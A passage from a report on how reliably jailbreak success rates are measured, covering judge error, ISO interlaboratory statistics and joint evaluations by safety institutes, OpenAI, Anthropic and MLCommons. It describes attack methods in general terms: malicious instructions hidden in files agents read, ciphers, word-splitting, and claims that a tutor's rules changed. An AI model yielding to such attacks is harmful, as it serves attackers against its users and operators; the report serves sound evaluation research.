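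False positives are also unlikely to make an attack count as universal. If the judge wrongly counted 4.6% of failures as successes, an attack that never worked would score about 3 successes in 72 requests, far short of the 54 needed to qualify. It could qualify only if the judge misclassified its replies far more often, as keyword matching did with the translated replies. FAR.AI's separate relevance test should catch most replies of that kind.

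Missed successes are more of a concern for the zeros on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because they can push even an attack that works on 90% of requests below the cut-off, as in the earlier example. But such an attack would usually pass the first two stages of the test, which require only 50%, so if the judge had missed many universal jailbreaks, they should show up as near misses in the final stage. Only a much worse judge, one that missed about half of the successes or more, would reject them at the first stage.

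The same judge found 385 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 among the expert's 500 attacks. If it missed 23% of successes for every attack, an attack would need a true success rate of about 97% to reach the 75% cut-off. More likely, the judge missed few successes from the strongest attacks and many from weaker ones, where the help was less complete. If so, it would probably have caught at least some equally strong attacks on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

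People labelled 100 random replies from each of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after the review, found no real successes. With zero in 100, the 95% interval for each model's true rate extends up to 3.7%. This suggests that the low rates for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were not simply the judge's mistake, although both models are older than the ones on the leaderboard. FAR.AI's judge may also favour OpenAI's models, since it is one of them and researchers have found that language models tend to prefer their own writing. But if it overrated the help in GPT-5.6 Sol's replies, that would have made the model look less safe.

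Judge error is a much bigger problem when comparing low success rates. If no jailbreak worked on either of two models, a judge with the false positive rates that FAR.AI found for GPT-5.5 and Gemini would still report success rates of 2.0% and 4.6%. On Gray Swan's tracker, the chemical-weapons rates for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon were about 4 points apart. Gray Swan's judge may well be more accurate than FAR.AI's, but if its false positive rates for the two models differed by a few points, that could account for most of the gap.

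When jailbreaks almost never succeed on a model, the judge flags few replies, so people can read them all to catch false positives. Successes that the judge misses are much harder to measure. If jailbreaks succeed on 1% of tries, people would have to label about 10,000 random replies to find 100 successes, and even then the 95% confidence interval for a miss rate of 24% would run from about 17% to 33%.

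## How measurement science compares laboratories

When two evaluators report different success rates for the same model, the difference may be due to chance or to how each evaluator works. Chemists and microbiologists have long dealt with this problem, because two laboratories that test the same food sample often disagree. They usually run an interlaboratory study, in which many laboratories measure the same item by the same method. The organisers then separate the variation within each laboratory from the variation between laboratories.

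### Repeatability and reproducibility

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets out the standard approach in ISO 5725, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*. Its first part divides accuracy into trueness, which is how close the average of many results comes to an accepted reference value, and precision, which is how close the results come to each other.

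Precision depends on what stays the same between measurements. Repeatability describes the spread of results when one operator measures the same item repeatedly in one laboratory, with the same method and equipment, within a short time. Reproducibility describes the spread when the laboratory, operator and equipment all change and only the method and the item stay the same.

The terms carry over to jailbreak tests as follows:

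| Interlaboratory study | Jailbreak test |
|---|---|
| Item | A frozen target system |
| Laboratory | An evaluator |
| Method | Requests, attacks, number of tries, settings and scoring rules |
| Measurement | One attempt, or the success rate over many attempts |

A reproducibility study strictly requires everyone to use the same method. The gap between one evaluator's one-shot rate and another's best-of-100 rate, for example, doesn't measure reproducibility. Before running such a study, evaluators would have to agree on everything in the method row of the table.

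Tests by human experts fit the scheme less well because repeated measurements have to be independent. An AISI expert who needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak could use it again in minutes, so a second attempt by the same person would mostly measure memory. An automated attack restarted with a new random seed is much closer to an independent repeat.

The basic model in ISO 5725 is

$$y_{ij} = m + B_i + e_{ij}.$$

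Here $y_{ij}$ is the $j$-th result from laboratory $i$, $m$ is the average over all laboratories, $B_i$ is the amount by which laboratory $i$ tends to read high or low, and $e_{ij}$ is random error. Statisticians call this a random-effects model, because it treats the participating laboratories as random draws from a larger population. If the laboratory effects have variance $\sigma_L^2$ and the errors have variance $\sigma_r^2$, then

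$$\sigma_R^2 = \sigma_L^2 + \sigma_r^2.$$

The repeatability standard deviation is $\sigma_r$, and the reproducibility standard deviation is $\sigma_R$. The second can never be smaller than the first.

### Three evaluators and one model

In an invented example, three evaluators each make 200 independent attempts on the same frozen model, using the same method, and find success rates of 20%, 30% and 40%. If all three had the same true rate, chance would produce a spread this large less than once in 10,000 studies.

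ISO's *Statistical analysis for evaluating the precision of binary measurement methods* (2021), also known as ISO/TR 27877, gives formulas for results that can only be yes or no. Applied to this example, they work like this:

1. A single attempt with success probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$. That is 0.16, 0.21 and 0.24 for the three evaluators, or about 0.20 on average.
2. A success rate based on 200 attempts has one two-hundredth of that variance, about 0.001.
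3. The three measured rates have a variance of 0.010 around their mean of 30%.
4. Subtracting the 0.001 that sampling explains leaves 0.009 for differences between the evaluators.

The corresponding standard deviations are 3.2 percentage points for sampling, 9.5 for the evaluators and 10 for both together.

Now suppose that one evaluator tests developer A's model and a different evaluator tests developer B's. Both results vary, so the variance of the difference is twice 0.010. For the gap to be larger than 95% of the gaps that would arise between two equally safe models, it has to exceed

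$$1.96\sqrt{2 \times 0.010} \approx 0.28,$$

or 28 points. Someone who considered only sampling noise would replace 0.010 with 0.001 and get about 9 points. A gap of 15 points between the two models would then look convincing, although the choice of evaluators could easily have produced it.

Increasing the number of attempts to 2,000 each would almost eliminate sampling noise but lower the threshold only from 28 points to 26.

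The evaluators' effect is easy to miss in data on single attempts, where it accounts for 4% of the variance (0.009 of about 0.213) because yes-or-no results vary so much from one attempt to the next. It accounts for 90% of the variance in a rate based on 200 attempts.

The 28-point threshold is very uncertain, because three evaluators are too few to estimate reliably how much evaluators in general differ. The standard correction for small samples (a $t$-distribution with two degrees of freedom) would raise it to about 61 points. For studies of methods that identify plant material, LaBudde and Harnly (2012), in *Probability of Identification*, recommend at least six laboratories and preferably eight to ten, with at least 12 repeats in each. They suggest enrolling 12 or more laboratories, since some will drop out or make mistakes. With fewer than six, they say, the conclusions apply only to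 the laboratories that took part. By that rule, the results show that these three evaluators differ from each other, but they don't establish how far a fourth would differ from them.

### Proficiency tests

An interlaboratory study of this kind examines a method. A proficiency test uses a similar arrangement to examine the laboratories. The organiser sends every participant the same item and compares each result $x$ with an assigned value $X$, usually by calculating a z-score:

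$$z = \frac{x - X}{\sigma_p}.$$

The organiser chooses $\sigma_p$ in advance, often according to how accurate the results need to be. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is acceptable, and a score outside that range is a warning. A laboratory that scores 3 or more in either direction is expected to find out what went wrong.

Suppose the assigned success rate for a test model is 30% and $\sigma_p$ is 4 percentage points. An evaluator who reports 42% gets a z-score of 3. If the organiser had set $\sigma_p$ at 10 points, the same result would score 1.2 and pass. For comparing developers, a sensible $\sigma_p$ would be small compared with the gaps evaluators report between models.

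The assigned value is harder to choose. Many organisers use the participants' consensus, which works if most participants are roughly right, but in jailbreak testing they might not be. If four of five evaluators counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, the consensus for some attacks could be above 90%, and the one evaluator that checked the content would get the bad score. Proficiency tests based on consensus can therefore show that an evaluator's results are unusual, but not that they are wrong.

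### Reference materials

Laboratories avoid this problem with reference materials, which are stable, uniform items with a property whose value and uncertainty are already known. A laboratory that measures the material and gets the wrong answer has a trueness problem, whatever the other laboratories found.

A saved checkpoint with open weights is useful as a reference material because every copy is identical and the weights do not age. Evaluators would also have to use the same system prompt, sampling settings and software to run the model, since small numerical differences can change some replies. Hosted services are much less suitable because the developer can change them between tests, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's substitute model.

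The checkpoint would also need a known attack success rate, which no physical instrument can measure. Experts would have to agree on what counts as success and then read thousands of replies. The resulting rate would hold only for the set of attacks and the number of tries they used.

A smaller step would be to share a set of expert-labelled replies from several developers' models. Each evaluator would run its judge on the set and report the judge's true and false positive rates. This would test only the judge, not the attacks or settings, but it would require few resources.

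### Laboratories that stand out

Before calculating the variances, the organisers look for laboratories whose results do not fit. The second part of ISO 5725, which ISO revised in 2025, includes a graphical check and two statistical tests. Cochran's test looks for a laboratory whose repeated results are unusually scattered. Grubbs' test looks for one whose average is unusually far from the others, using

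$$G = \frac{|\text{most extreme average} - \text{mean of all averages}|}{s},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the averages.

If five evaluators found 19%, 20%, 21%, 22% and 45%, the mean would be 25.4% and the standard deviation 11.0 points, so $G$ would be 1.78. That is just above 1.764, which chance alone would exceed in only 1% of studies with five laboratories. In the earlier example with 20%, 30% and 40%, $G$ is 1.0. With three results, Grubbs' test can flag one only if the other two are practically equal.

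Cochran's test is of little use for single yes/no attempts, because their variance is determined by the success rate. Results from an evaluator with a rate near 50% would always look more scattered than results from one with a rate near 5%. The test makes more sense if each evaluator repeats the whole run several times and reports a rate for each run.

An unusual result is not enough reason to leave an evaluator out. LaBudde and Harnly remove laboratories only for a cause, such as spoiled samples or a failure to follow instructions. This rule is even more important in jailbreak testing, where a high result may come from skill. If four teams find no universal jailbreak and a fifth finds one, the model is vulnerable. Averaging the fifth team's result with the others, or dropping it, would hide the study's most useful finding. Evaluators who want to know how well a model resists the best attackers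 should report the strongest confirmed result separately from the average.

### Why the usual formulas fail near 0% and 100%

ISO limits the basic method in ISO 5725 to measurements on a continuous scale whose results are approximately normal, meaning that they follow a bell curve. The method was not designed for jailbreak attempts. A success rate near 50% over many attempts comes close to meeting these conditions, but a rate near zero does not.

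A normal distribution allows for negative rates, which are impossible. If evaluators' rates for a well-defended model averaged 3% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, a normal distribution would predict a negative rate for about one evaluator in six.

The random error also depends on the rate. ISO 5725 assumes that all laboratories have the same repeatability variance, but the variance of a single attempt, $p(1-p)$, is 0.25 at a rate of 50% and about 0.02 at 2%. An evaluator who applied the variance from a weak model to a strong one would greatly overstate the noise.

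When every result is the same, the formulas estimate every variance as zero. In an example from ISO's report, five laboratories each examined five rats and found a particular effect in all of them, so the estimated repeatability, between-laboratory and reproducibility variances were all zero. If three evaluators each found no successes in 200 attempts on a model, the formulas would also give zero variance, which would look like perfect agreement. But the 95% interval for zero in 200 extends to about 1.9%, so one evaluator's true rate could be 0.1% and another's 1.5%.

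Statistical tests for differences between laboratories also need more data when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. The usual chi-squared test requires at least five expected successes and five expected failures per laboratory. At a success rate of 30%, 17 attempts per laboratory are enough, but at 1%, each laboratory needs 500. ISO recommends Fisher's exact test for smaller samples because it calculates the probabilities directly.

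One of ISO's examples shows how much the choice of statistical test matters. Five laboratories each tested a chemical three times for its potential to cause skin allergies. Four laboratories got three positive results each, and the fifth got one positive and two negatives. If all five were equally likely to get a negative, the probability that both negatives would come from the same laboratory is 0.14, so Fisher's test gives only weak evidence that the laboratories differ.

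Another method in the same report compares pairs of results. Two results from the same laboratory agreed 87% of the time, and two from different laboratories 73% of the time. Testing the difference between these percentages gives a probability of 0.01, but this overstates the evidence because the test treats the percentages as if they came from 100 independent pairs of each kind, when the study had only 15 results. Fisher's test is more trustworthy here. The same mistake is easy to make with AI models, because they can produce thousands of closely related replies.

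### Models designed for yes/no results

Takeshita and Suzuki (2020), in *Precision for binary measurement methods and results under beta-binomial distributions*, replace the bell curve with a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. Each laboratory's own success probability comes from this distribution, and its yes/no results then follow that probability. With parameters $a$ and $b$, the average probability is $a/(a+b)$, and the share of the variance of a single result that comes from differences between laboratories is

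$$\frac{\sigma_L^2}{\sigma_R^2} = \frac{1}{a+b+1}.$$

For the three evaluators, a 4% share means $a+b$ is about 22. Unlike a bell curve, the model can describe a group of evaluators in which most rates are near zero and a few are much higher.

In the probability-of-detection approach, each laboratory tests samples at several concentrations, many times each, and plots the share of positive results against the concentration. The organisers can then find the concentration at which a laboratory detects the substance half the time, or 95% of the time. This level of detection is a number rather than a yes or no, so the organisers can estimate how much it varies between laboratories. ISO's *Reproducibility of the level of detection (LOD) of binary methods* (2023) explains why the spread matters as well as the average. A method might detect three bacteria per millilitre on average but need far more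 in some laboratories, and a user who knew only the average would trust the method too much.

In jailbreak tests, the number of tries could serve a similar purpose to concentration. An evaluator could report how many tries it takes to reach a 50% success rate. This would be 69 tries for a model on which every request had a 1% chance of success per try, and 693 for one on which the chance was 0.1%. A short test would probably report success rates close to zero for both models, but this measure would clearly distinguish them. It would fail for a model on which most requests never succeed, because the success rate would not reach 50% after any number of tries.

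Methods built for binary data can still give misleading margins of error. *A new profile likelihood confidence interval for the mean probability of detection* (2013) examined an interval from the guidelines of AOAC International, which sets standards for laboratory methods. Under some conditions, the interval contained the true average much less often than it should have.

### Logistic mixed models

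The methods so far deal with one item at a time, but a comparison of developers involves several models, many requests and perhaps several evaluators. A logistic mixed model can include all of them at once. It works with the odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, and adds up the effects on a logarithmic scale:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \mu + M_m + E_e + Q_q.$$

The terms after the overall level $\mu$ are the effects of model $m$, evaluator $e$ and request $q$. The analyst usually estimates a separate value for each model, because those particular models are of interest, but treats the requests and evaluators as samples from larger populations and estimates the variances of their effects. The name "mixed" refers to this combination of two kinds of effect.

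The logarithmic scale prevents rates below 0% or above 100%. Suppose one evaluator finds a 30% success rate where another finds 40%. The second evaluator's odds are about 1.56 times as high. Applying that factor to a model with a 2% success rate gives 3.1%, whereas adding the same 10 points would give 12%. A given evaluator effect therefore changes a rate by many points near the middle of the scale and by very few near the ends.

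Comparing models by log odds does not solve the problem of zero successes. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a model that no attack has broken has no finite estimate. FAR.AI's counts of zero for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would cause this problem. Analysts can get a finite estimate by adding an assumption about how much models are likely to differ, but the result then depends partly on that assumption.

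The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends these models for AI testing in AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report first distinguishes two quantities a test can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the particular questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Trying 50 harmful requests 1,000 times each would measure the success rate on those 50 almost perfectly, but 50 requests are still a small sample of everything an attacker might ask.

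NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, says the team tested the approach with results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because generalized accuracy, the broader measure, has a larger margin of error. The statistical mixed models often gave narrower margins for generalized accuracy than simpler methods did, but they required more assumptions.

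Claims about a wider population also depend on how the evaluator chose the sample. LaBudde and Harnly warn that results from test materials picked by judgement support no statistical statement about other materials. An evaluator can therefore use FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks, but not the expert's 500, to estimate how common universal jailbreaks are among all the possible combinations.

NIST's summary also shows how a mixed model can distinguish systems or tasks that have the same average score. The language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems. Their scores varied more from question to question on the set about small tables, while their answers to the same question were less consistent on the set about logical fallacies. Separating these two kinds of variation would be useful for jailbreaks too, because the variation between requests affects how quickly a jailbreak's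 success rate against a model rises with more tries.

### Prompts that varied more than people

*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) applied a logistic mixed model to jailbreaks. Twenty-six red-teamers wrote 726 prompts, half with text only and half with text and an image. Van Doren and Ford sent each prompt to four models, and 17 annotators rated how harmful the replies were without knowing which model had written them.

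The estimated variance was 3.67 between prompts and 0.43 between participants, whom the main text calls annotators. If a typical prompt had a 30% chance of a harmful rating from a typical annotator, a prompt one standard deviation (the square root of the variance) stronger would have a 75% chance. The typical prompt would have a 45% chance with an annotator one standard deviation harsher.

Averaging over more prompts or annotators reduces the error each contributes, so the larger variance does not necessarily cause the larger error in the average. Dividing the prompt variance of 3.67 by 726 prompts gives 0.005, and dividing the annotator variance of 0.43 by 17 annotators gives 0.025. New annotators would probably have changed the overall success rate more than new prompts would. With only 20 prompts and the same 17 annotators, the prompts would matter far more.

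The study's margins of error are probably too small. Its statistical model has an effect for each prompt but none for each reply, so it treats the 17 ratings of one reply as nearly independent evidence about the AI model that wrote it. The annotators mostly agreed with each other, so the 47,408 ratings contain much less information than the same number of independent ratings would. For example, the study reports a statistically significant difference between OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 on prompts with images, but their success rates were 8% and 7% on 363 prompts, a gap well within sampling noise.

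### When an evaluator's effect changes the ranking

In the logistic model above, each evaluator shifts every model's odds by the same factor. This cannot change a ranking if each evaluator tests all the models. But an evaluator may be harsher on one developer's model than on another's, which is an interaction between evaluator and model. The table shows invented success rates for both cases.

| | Developer A's model | Developer B's model |
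|---|---|---|
| First evaluator | 20% | 30% |
| Second evaluator, harsher on both models | 29% | 41% |
| Second evaluator, harsher only on A | 40% | 30% |

In the middle row, the second evaluator's odds are about 1.6 times as high for both models, and A still looks safer. In the last row, the two evaluators disagree about which model is safer, and neither could detect a problem from its own result alone.

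A uniform shift is harmless only when the same evaluator tests both models. If the harsher evaluator in the middle row had tested only A and the first evaluator only B, the results would have been 29% and 30%, and A's advantage would have almost vanished. This is why the threshold in the three-evaluator example was as high as 28 points. If one evaluator had tested both models, and evaluators differed only by a uniform shift, it would have been about 9.

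The threshold rises again if there is an interaction, meaning that the evaluator's effect varies from model to model. If that variation had a standard deviation of 5 points, the threshold for one evaluator with 200 attempts per model would be about 16 points. Unlimited attempts would lower it only to 14, because the evaluator would repeat the same bias every time. Four evaluators who each tested both models would lower it to about 8.

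Van Doren and Ford's results show how such an interaction could arise:

| Model | Developer | With images | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 8% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Anthropic | 7% | 14% |
| Pixtral 12B | Mistral | 61% | 64% |
| Qwen VL Plus | Alibaba | 45% | 32% |

An evaluator who used only text would find almost no difference between GPT-4o and Qwen VL Plus, while one who used images would find that Qwen failed more than five times as often. If each published a single success rate per model, their disagreement would look like an unexplained interaction between evaluator and model, even though the prompt format caused it. A judge that misreads one developer's style, or attacks tuned on one developer's model, would have the same effect.

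Some interactions depend on the scale. If a harsher evaluator raises one model's rate from 30% to 40% and another's from 2% to 3.1%, the increases differ greatly in percentage points but are about equal in log odds. No change of scale can remove a reversed ranking, where two evaluators put the same models in opposite orders. Detecting a reversal reliably requires several evaluators to test the same set of models, which statisticians call a crossed design. Joint tests of AI systems by several evaluators are still rare.

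## What joint tests by several evaluators have found

A few groups of evaluators have tested AI models together, and these tests are the closest the field has come to interlaboratory studies. Each gives some idea of how large one or more sources of variation in jailbreak success rates can be, though none was designed mainly to estimate how much those rates vary between evaluators.

Governments ran three of the exercises through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which they set up in 2024. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Network has ten members, including the US, the UK, Japan and Singapore. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

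### One model tested by three institutes

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on arithmetic problems and reading comprehension. These are tests of ability, not of resistance to jailbreaks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the scores:

| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
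|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, first results | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Arithmetic, after debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

In the arithmetic test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the US score, although the two institutes had used the same examples. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the differences to how a program extracted the final answer from the model's reply and how long the reply could be. After they aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2, and the standard deviation of the three institutes' scores fell from 3.4 points to 0.9.

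In jailbreak tests, the judge and the limit on reply length correspond to these two details. Scoring mistakes are easy to find in an arithmetic problem because the answer is known, but evaluators who disagree about a jailbreak may have no such answer to check against.

The teams' final scores may also appear to agree slightly more than they should. The teams looked for mistakes because their scores differed, so they could have missed a mistake that brought two scores closer together. They later discussed registering their plans before testing.

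The institutes deliberately used different prompts for the reading comprehension test. The UK gave basic instructions with no examples, and Singapore gave basic instructions with four examples. The US gave no examples but asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its instructions. The three scores have a standard deviation of about 4.7 points, while the UK and US stated uncertainties of only 0.4 and 0.3 for their own scores. Sampling noise therefore explains very little of the spread, which most likely came from the prompts.

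The 4.7 points are not a reproducibility standard deviation in ISO's sense, because the institutes used different methods. The 4.2-point difference between Singapore and the UK comes close to isolating the effect of the examples. The 9.4-point difference between the US and the UK combines the effects of reasoning and better instructions.

### Attacks in ten languages

The Network's next exercise did include attacks. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe tests of Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B in ten languages, but do not say which results belong to which model. The full set had 699 prompts per language, 251 of which tested what they call jailbreaking.

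Many of those 251 prompts tried to make the model break an instruction, such as keeping a password secret, so a successful attack did not always get the model to help with something harmful. The team also put the protective instruction in the same message as the attack instead of in a system prompt, so a model trained to rank instructions by source could not use the source to tell them apart.

Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages and used a third model as the judge. Institutes with speakers of each language then checked the verdicts. Australia and Japan reran the Mandarin and Japanese tests with the same settings but slightly different computing setups. These reruns came closest to an interlaboratory study of attacks, but the Network's summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), doesn't give a figure for how much the results changed.

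The gap between the two models depended heavily on the language. Japan's team reported these success rates for the attacks:

| | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 26.3% | 63.7% |
| Model 2 | 23% | 33% |

The models were about 3 points apart in English and 31 points apart in Japanese, so an evaluator who tested only in English would have called them nearly equal.

Results also depended on the type of attack. In French, both models responded acceptably to over 90% of attacks that hid forbidden words by splitting them into pieces, but to only about 20% of those that manipulated the format of the output. Some replies were acceptable because the model misunderstood the prompt. In one French test, the attacker used a simple cipher to disguise a topic the model was supposed to avoid, and the model passed because it decoded the question wrongly and never reached the topic.

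Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the replies. The rest are harder to interpret because each language had its own annotators, so the exercise mixed the effect of the language with the effect of the people judging it. For example, French and English annotators disagreed about whether two similar replies gave usable instructions. Canada's team judged the Cantonese replies partly by Canadian copyright law, which allowed anyone to copy one of the supposedly protected poems.

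### How often the judge disagreed with people

The judge and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. These totals probably include disagreements about whether a reply was a refusal as well as whether it was acceptable. In French, the total was 8.3%, but the judge and the annotators agreed on acceptability 97% of the time.

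Disagreements were most common on the attack prompts in every language the institutes tested them in, except English. A common mistake was to accept a reply that gave the harmful content after a warning. In one French test, the password was "Delta012". The model declined to reveal it but added that it was not "Delta012", and the judge decided that the secret was safe.

Japan's team published a fuller breakdown for 400 plain requests, with no attack added:

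| | Unacceptable according to people | Unacceptable according to the judge | Missed by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 81 | 41 | 40 (49%) |
| Model 2 | 30 | 11 | 19 (63%) |

Human labelers marked 20.3% of Model 1's replies and 7.5% of Model 2's as unacceptable, a gap of almost 13 points. The gap was 7.5 points according to the judge's verdicts. The judge missed a larger share of Model 2's unacceptable replies, but there were only 30 of them, so the difference in miss rates could be due to chance.

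The annotators agreed with the judge on all 52 replies that it marked as unacceptable. Their agreement may not have been fully independent, because they could see the judge's verdicts and knew which model had written each reply. Korea's team found that its reviewers sometimes reconsidered after seeing the judge's output. The four reviewers also disagreed with each other on some replies, and sometimes changed their own answers on a second reading. Independent annotators might therefore disagree with the judge more often than the published rates suggest.

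### Agents, tools and two judges

In its third exercise, the Network tested agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* summarised the results in July 2025, and Seah, Zheng and colleagues published the full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, in 2026.

One part of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents worked through about 1,500 tasks in nine languages with simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless, but a file or message the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction. A third group was harmless but easy to carry out unsafely, such as posting a file that included a password.

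Human annotators passed at most about 57% of one agent's attempts in any language, and at most about 35% of the other's. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, on some tasks, if it could not use the tools. The pass rate therefore reflects both safety and ability, and subtracting it from 100% does not give an attack success rate.

Two models judged the same records of what the agents did. One disagreed with the human annotators about 23% of the time and the other about 28%, and in most languages the judges were more lenient than the annotators. Using two judges on the same records makes it possible to separate differences between judges from differences between agents, which the language exercise could not do because it had only one judge. But as in that exercise, the annotators could see the judges' verdicts, and each language had its own annotators.

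The other part of the exercise, on cybersecurity, was better designed to find the effects of test settings. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two models on the same hacking challenges, starting from a shared baseline of temperature 0.7, ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each evaluator then varied different settings. If their baseline results agree, a later change in results is more likely to come from the setting than from the evaluator.

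One model's accuracy fell as the temperature rose, while the other's hardly changed. Doubling the token limit produced almost no additional successes. The models also ran into faults in the simulated computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so some of those failures may be due more to the test than to the models.

The institutes analysed the results with a hierarchical statistical model, similar to the mixed models used to compare laboratories. But the challenges, like the arithmetic test, measured the AI models' capabilities rather than what they would refuse to do.

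### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other company's public models. Both relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model that would have interfered with the tests. This made the tests a closer comparison of the models themselves, though other differences between the services may have remained.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models. Its main jailbreak test used 60 forbidden questions with about 20 variations of each. The reasoning models from both companies resisted most attempts, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which do not reason before answering, were clearly weaker. The Claude models scored slightly below OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

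OpenAI's researchers then read a large selection of the failures and concluded that most of this small difference came from the automated grader. The grader made mistakes on every model, but more often on Claude. It tended to err when a model steered the user towards something harmless instead of refusing bluntly. In one example, a landlord asked how to turn away certain tenants without admitting why, and both Claude models answered with lawful screening criteria. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which opened with an explicit refusal, but failed Opus 4, which went straight to the advice.

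The choice of score probably made these mistakes matter more. OpenAI reported how well each model did on the most harmful tenth of attempts. Suppose a model never gives a harmful reply in 1,200 attempts, but the grader wrongly flags 36 of its replies (3%) as fully harmful. All 36 land in the worst tenth, which has 120 replies, so the model appears to fail on 30% of them. If the grader wrongly flags only 1% of the replies from an equally safe model, that model appears to fail on 10%, so a 2-point difference in grading errors produces a 20-point gap in scores.

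The manual review is good evidence that the grader treated the companies' models differently, but weaker evidence that the models were equally robust. If the researchers read only the replies that the grader had marked as harmful, they could find false alarms but not harmful replies it had missed.

In another test, OpenAI told each model to act as a mathematics tutor and not reveal the answers, then tried to talk it into revealing them. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 with its reasoning switched off resisted best. Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to authority or sympathy better than o3 did, but it gave in more often to claims that the tutoring rules had changed. An evaluator could change which of the two ranked higher by using more of one kind of argument.

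Matching the conditions also meant leaving out a protection that OpenAI's customers could use. OpenAI's models accept an extra layer of instructions, called a developer message, that Claude lacks. OpenAI left it out of the main comparison, although including it raised GPT-4.1's score to above 0.75 and o3's to above 0.98.

In another test, OpenAI replayed on Claude models the conversations that its red-teamers had developed against OpenAI's own models, and the Claude models did very well. OpenAI said this was to be expected and warned against treating the results as exact comparisons.

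In the exchange, Anthropic mainly tested how models behave in simulated situations, including whether they cooperate with misuse. According to a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did worse than comparable Claude models, particularly on cooperation with harmful requests.

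How safe o4-mini looked depended on who tested it. It was among the strongest models on OpenAI's jailbreak test and among the more worrying ones in Anthropic's misuse tests. These results could both be correct, because the tests measured different behaviour. Each company kept its own procedure largely the same across the models it compared, but since the two companies ran different tests, the exchange cannot show how much of the disagreement came from the evaluator and how much from the choice of test.

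### MLCommons' shared jailbreak test

MLCommons set out to build a standard jailbreak test that many organisations could run. Goel, Parrish and colleagues introduced a draft, version 0.5, in *AILuminate Security* (October 2025). They applied every attack technique in the test to each of 1,200 harmful requests in 12 categories. They then measured the difference between each system's share of safe replies with and without the attacks, which they call the resilience gap.

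Across the 39 text systems, the average share of safe replies fell from 79.9% to 60.1% when an attack was added. The systems, requests and judge stayed the same, so the drop should reflect the attack alone. Comparing the two scores also removes some of the effect of borderline requests, because a system that answers them without an attack starts from a lower score.

The judge's errors make this comparison less reliable. On 921 test items altered with the attack techniques, it missed 17.1% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe ones. Correcting for these errors would lower the average rate of unsafe replies under attack from 39.9% to about 19%. But the same correction would turn the rate without attacks, 20.1%, into minus 18%, which is impossible. Either the judge wrongly flagged fewer safe replies to the plain requests, or the test set was harder to judge than the benchmark's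 usual replies. If the attacks made the judge more likely to flag safe replies, part of the resilience gap comes from the judge.

MLCommons grades each system by dividing its rate of unsafe replies by that of a reference system. This does not cancel false alarms, where the judge marks safe replies as unsafe, although Goel and colleagues argue that the grading compensates for noise. Suppose a system gives unsafe replies 10% of the time and the reference does so 5% of the time. With the judge's published error rates, their measured rates would be about 35% and 32%. The system would be graded "Good", as if it were about as safe as the reference, but its true rate is twice the reference's and would earn only "Fair".

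Results also depended on which attacks the benchmark included. All but one of the techniques lowered at least one system's share of safe replies by more than 30 percentage points, but the weakest had almost no effect on average. The benchmark gives each technique equal weight, so adding weak ones makes every system look more resistant. Goel and colleagues conclude that the choice of techniques should reflect how people attack systems in practice.

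The results are anonymous, so readers can't use them to compare developers. All the models had open weights. MLCommons also ran the tests itself, so the results don't show whether another evaluator using the same benchmark would get the same scores.

MLCommons released version 0.7 in February 2026. It provides a system for classifying single-message jailbreaks by how they work, with each attack in exactly one category, rather than a new set of scores. The categories should help evaluators choose comparable sets of attacks and describe what they left out. MLCommons also advised checking the judge separately on each family of attacks.

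MLCommons had planned to release version 1.0 of its jailbreak test in the first quarter of 2026 and to publish scores with it. Its benchmark page lists version 0.5, marked as a draft.

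## A test design that separates developer differences from noise

Each joint test so far has measured one or two sources of variation and left the others mixed together. A study that separated them would need several evaluators, several releases from each developer and several judges. Researchers have tried most parts of the design proposed below, but no joint test has combined them.

### Who tests what

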